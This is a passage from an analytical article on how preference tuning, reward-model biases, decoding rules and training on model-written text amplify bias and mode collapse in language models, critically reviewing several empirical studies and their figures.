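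Even a slight preference among raters for more probable text can make the tuned model strongly favour it. Suppose the original model gives two equally good responses probabilities of 60% and 40%, with α at 0.5 and β at 0.1. In the standard model of pairwise choice, raters would pick the more probable response only 55% of the time. Tuning raises the original probabilities to the power of 6, so the tuned model would write that response 92% of the time. This sharpening doesn't always favour the majority group, because a group's share can be split among many different texts, as in the earlier example where sharpening whole texts made "she" less common.

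The result is often called mode collapse, because the output concentrates on the most probable response. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that alignment often reduces creativity and diversity of meaning in this way. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses instead of preferences, can leave models either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

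Verbalized Sampling, the remedy from Zhang and colleagues, is a prompting method. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a user asks the model for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, and software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The model generates the stated probabilities as text, so they may not match the probabilities it actually assigns to the jokes.

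Many developers train a reward model to imitate human raters, and this model can add its own distortions. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, list formatting or jargon. Across all features, the reward models they tested disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of comparisons.

Bharadwaj and colleagues trace reward models' bias toward features such as lists, jargon and vagueness to skews in the training data. In that data, when only one of two responses was a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The models preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs rewritten to test for this bias. Because the two figures come from different sets of responses, the gap between them doesn't establish amplification. People also tended to prefer lists in the rewritten pairs, and the models disagreed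 with them only about 15% of the time. The evidence of amplification is stronger for jargon and vagueness, where disagreement exceeded 50%. Adding training pairs in which the exaggerated response was the rejected one reduced overall disagreement to 32.5%. The study did not test features related to gender or race.

### When models train on model-written text

Text from language models also ends up on the web, where developers may collect it to train new models. Any distortion the decoding rule introduced then becomes part of their training data.

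Suppose a model gives one of two options a probability of 60%, and each new model learns exactly the output of the one before. With plain sampling at a temperature of 1, the share stays at 60% apart from chance variation. At a temperature of 0.9 it reaches 67% after five rounds, and at 0.5 it reaches 96% after three. Greedy decoding raises it to 100% in the first round, and it stays there in every later round.

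Human writing slows this process down. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove a limit for the case where people keep adding new examples. Each round adds m examples from people and k from the current model. Let δ be the most by which a model's average bias can differ from that of its training data. The bias then never moves further from the original human level than

δ · (m + k) / m

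The formula follows from the model's share of the training data, which approaches k/(m + k) after many rounds. If the model's output has an excess bias B, the data have an excess of B · k/(m + k), and the next model adds at most δ. The bias stops growing when B = δ + B · k/(m + k), and solving for B gives the formula. The limit is 5δ if 80% of new examples come from the model and 2δ if half do.

The loop is stable if δ is small, as it is when outputs behave like samples from the training data. In a test on labelling images, δ was large. For activities where women made up about 70% of the people in the data, the first model labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, that figure rose to 97% when 80% of the images were model-labelled, and to 95% when half were. For activities where men were the majority, the share labelled as men rose.

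For text, Taori and Hashimoto used the sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts*. They began with 20,000 human examples and added 5,000 per round, including 4,000 with model-generated continuations. In each round, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2 on all the data collected so far. The table compares top-p sampling at 0.9 with beam search of width 10 over 13 rounds.

| Measure | Top-p, first model | Top-p, last model | Beam search, first model | Beam search, last model |
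|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations | 14.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per text | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

In this loop, toxicity stayed level under top-p sampling and drifted downwards under beam search. The researchers also counted quotation marks, because repetitive outputs tended to be full of them. Under beam search, this count more than doubled and exceeded the limit they had predicted from the first model's error.

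Toxicity stayed stable under top-p sampling, but the model's output was less toxic than its original data. In that data, 23% of continuations were toxic, against 14.5% in the first model's output. By the last round, models had written the continuations in about 61% of the training examples, so the toxic share of the data must have fallen to about 18%. The output stayed at 14.5% probably because later models had more data and fitted it more closely, which offset the decline. Taori and Hashimoto give this explanation for why toxicity did not fall further under beam search.

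Training each model for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its data, also made beam search more stable. The last model wrote 0.8 quotation marks per text instead of 5.7. But perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599, so few developers would want this remedy.

### Does fairness fail first?

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) claims that training on model-written text makes a model less fair before it seriously damages the model's general ability. If so, developers who watch only general test scores would miss the harm.

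They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small base model, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. For five rounds, the model then generated new biographies and was trained on them. In the seeded version, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so it generated only about half of the text. In the few-shot version, it generated whole biographies from a prompt with three human examples. The recursive runs kept training the same model, while the restarted runs trained a fresh copy of the starting model each round.

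To measure fairness, the researchers gave the model biographies and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they subtracted the model's accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's. The gender gap is the square root of the average squared difference across professions. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%.

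After the initial training on human biographies, the gap was 13.2 points and the MMLU score was 42.1%. A control run continued training on the human biographies for four more rounds.

| Training text | Gap, round 1 | Gap, round 4 | Gap, round 5 | MMLU, round 1 | MMLU, round 4 | MMLU, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 12.6 | 12.6 | – | 40.3% | 34.6% | – |
| Seeded, recursive | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 42.0% | 33.8% | 32.1% |
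| Few-shot, recursive | 16.4 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 40.6% | 26.9% | 24.6% |
| Seeded, restarted | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 42.2% | 39.3% | 39.1% |
| Few-shot, restarted | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 41.5% | 39.4% | 37.3% |

The first round supports the claim. The gap rose by about three to four points in every run with model-written text, while MMLU fell by less than two points. With human text the gap stayed between 11 and 13, so extra training alone does not explain the rise. However, the two few-shot runs had almost identical gaps in that round (16.36 and 16.39), so together they provide little more evidence than one run.

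General performance dropped too much in the later rounds to be called "comparatively stable". In the seeded recursive run, the MMLU score lost almost 60% of its margin over guessing. In the few-shot recursive run, it fell to the level of guessing, while the gender gap returned almost to its starting point. A developer who checked only the last round of that run would miss the earlier change in the gap.

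The fall in MMLU is also weak evidence of damage from model-written text, because human-written biographies caused nearly as large a drop as seeded ones over four rounds. Repeated training on a small set of short biographies evidently makes the model forget other subjects. Proskurina and colleagues also point to improving perplexity, but they measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement could come from the text becoming more uniform rather than the model becoming better.

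The restarted runs are the best evidence that bias can rise with little general damage, but they are weaker evidence that it compounds, because most of the effect appeared after the first round of training on model-written text. The seeded gap was 17.5 points after one round and 17.9 after five, with a dip to 14.2 in between.

Attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of the rise in the average squared difference in the seeded recursive run. By the last round, the model recognised male attorneys 49 points more often than female ones, and whenever it did not answer "attorney", it answered "paralegal". It recognised male nurses 43 points less often than female ones, choosing "physician" instead. Both errors follow familiar stereotypes, but the differences for other professions changed erratically. The difference for physicians went from 5 points to 44 and then to 12 in consecutive rounds.

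Two other measures of bias moved in opposite directions. The score on one test of gendered associations doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 in the seeded recursive run. On the gender questions in CrowS-Pairs, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype fell from 57.8% to 55.6%, although the paper says it generally increased. The evidence supports an early rise in occupational bias in one small model, but not a general rule that fairness deteriorates first.

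### What mixing in human text changes

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, ran a longer loop, of ten generations, with political news. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 articles, a third each from left-leaning, centre and right-leaning outlets, and had it write the same number of articles to train the next model. They used a classifier to rate the slant of each article.

Before fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles counted as right-leaning. The share was 53.7% after fine-tuning on the balanced human articles. In the loop, it reached 67.6% by the sixth generation and then levelled off. The model generated its articles deterministically, so a slant towards the right could grow even without new right-leaning data, much as greedy decoding amplifies an uneven choice.

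Adding human text made a large difference. When a random 10% of the human articles were included in each round, the right-leaning share was 41.9% in the tenth generation, and the text remained coherent. Keeping all earlier training data, including the original articles, gave a share of 42.7%. Near-memorisation, the remedy Taori and Hashimoto proposed, delayed the shift but did not prevent it, and made the writing worse.

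The measurements of slant are less certain than these figures suggest. The classifier was trained on human articles and was highly accurate on them, but GPT-2's articles were often repetitive or incoherent. One early example about immigration repeated "Trump is not retreating on the deportation force" several times. The classifier labeled it centrist with over 99% confidence, but the researchers judged that it leaned right.

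Wang and colleagues also argue that slant and declining quality have separate causes, because they correlate with changes in different neurons. Of 9,216 neurons, changes in 3,243 correlated with changes in slant and changes in 1,033 with changes in quality, and 389 were in both groups. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap is consistent with separate causes, but these correlations cannot establish what the neurons do.

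In a second experiment, the first model trained only on centrist articles. Adding human text again kept the writing coherent, but the share of centrist output still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. This rise brought the output closer to the human articles, which were all centrist, though Wang and colleagues count it as a failure to stop amplification. In the first experiment, human text likewise kept the right-leaning share closer to one third, the share in the human articles. In both cases, human text pulled the output towards its own slant, so adding it reduces bias only if it is balanced.
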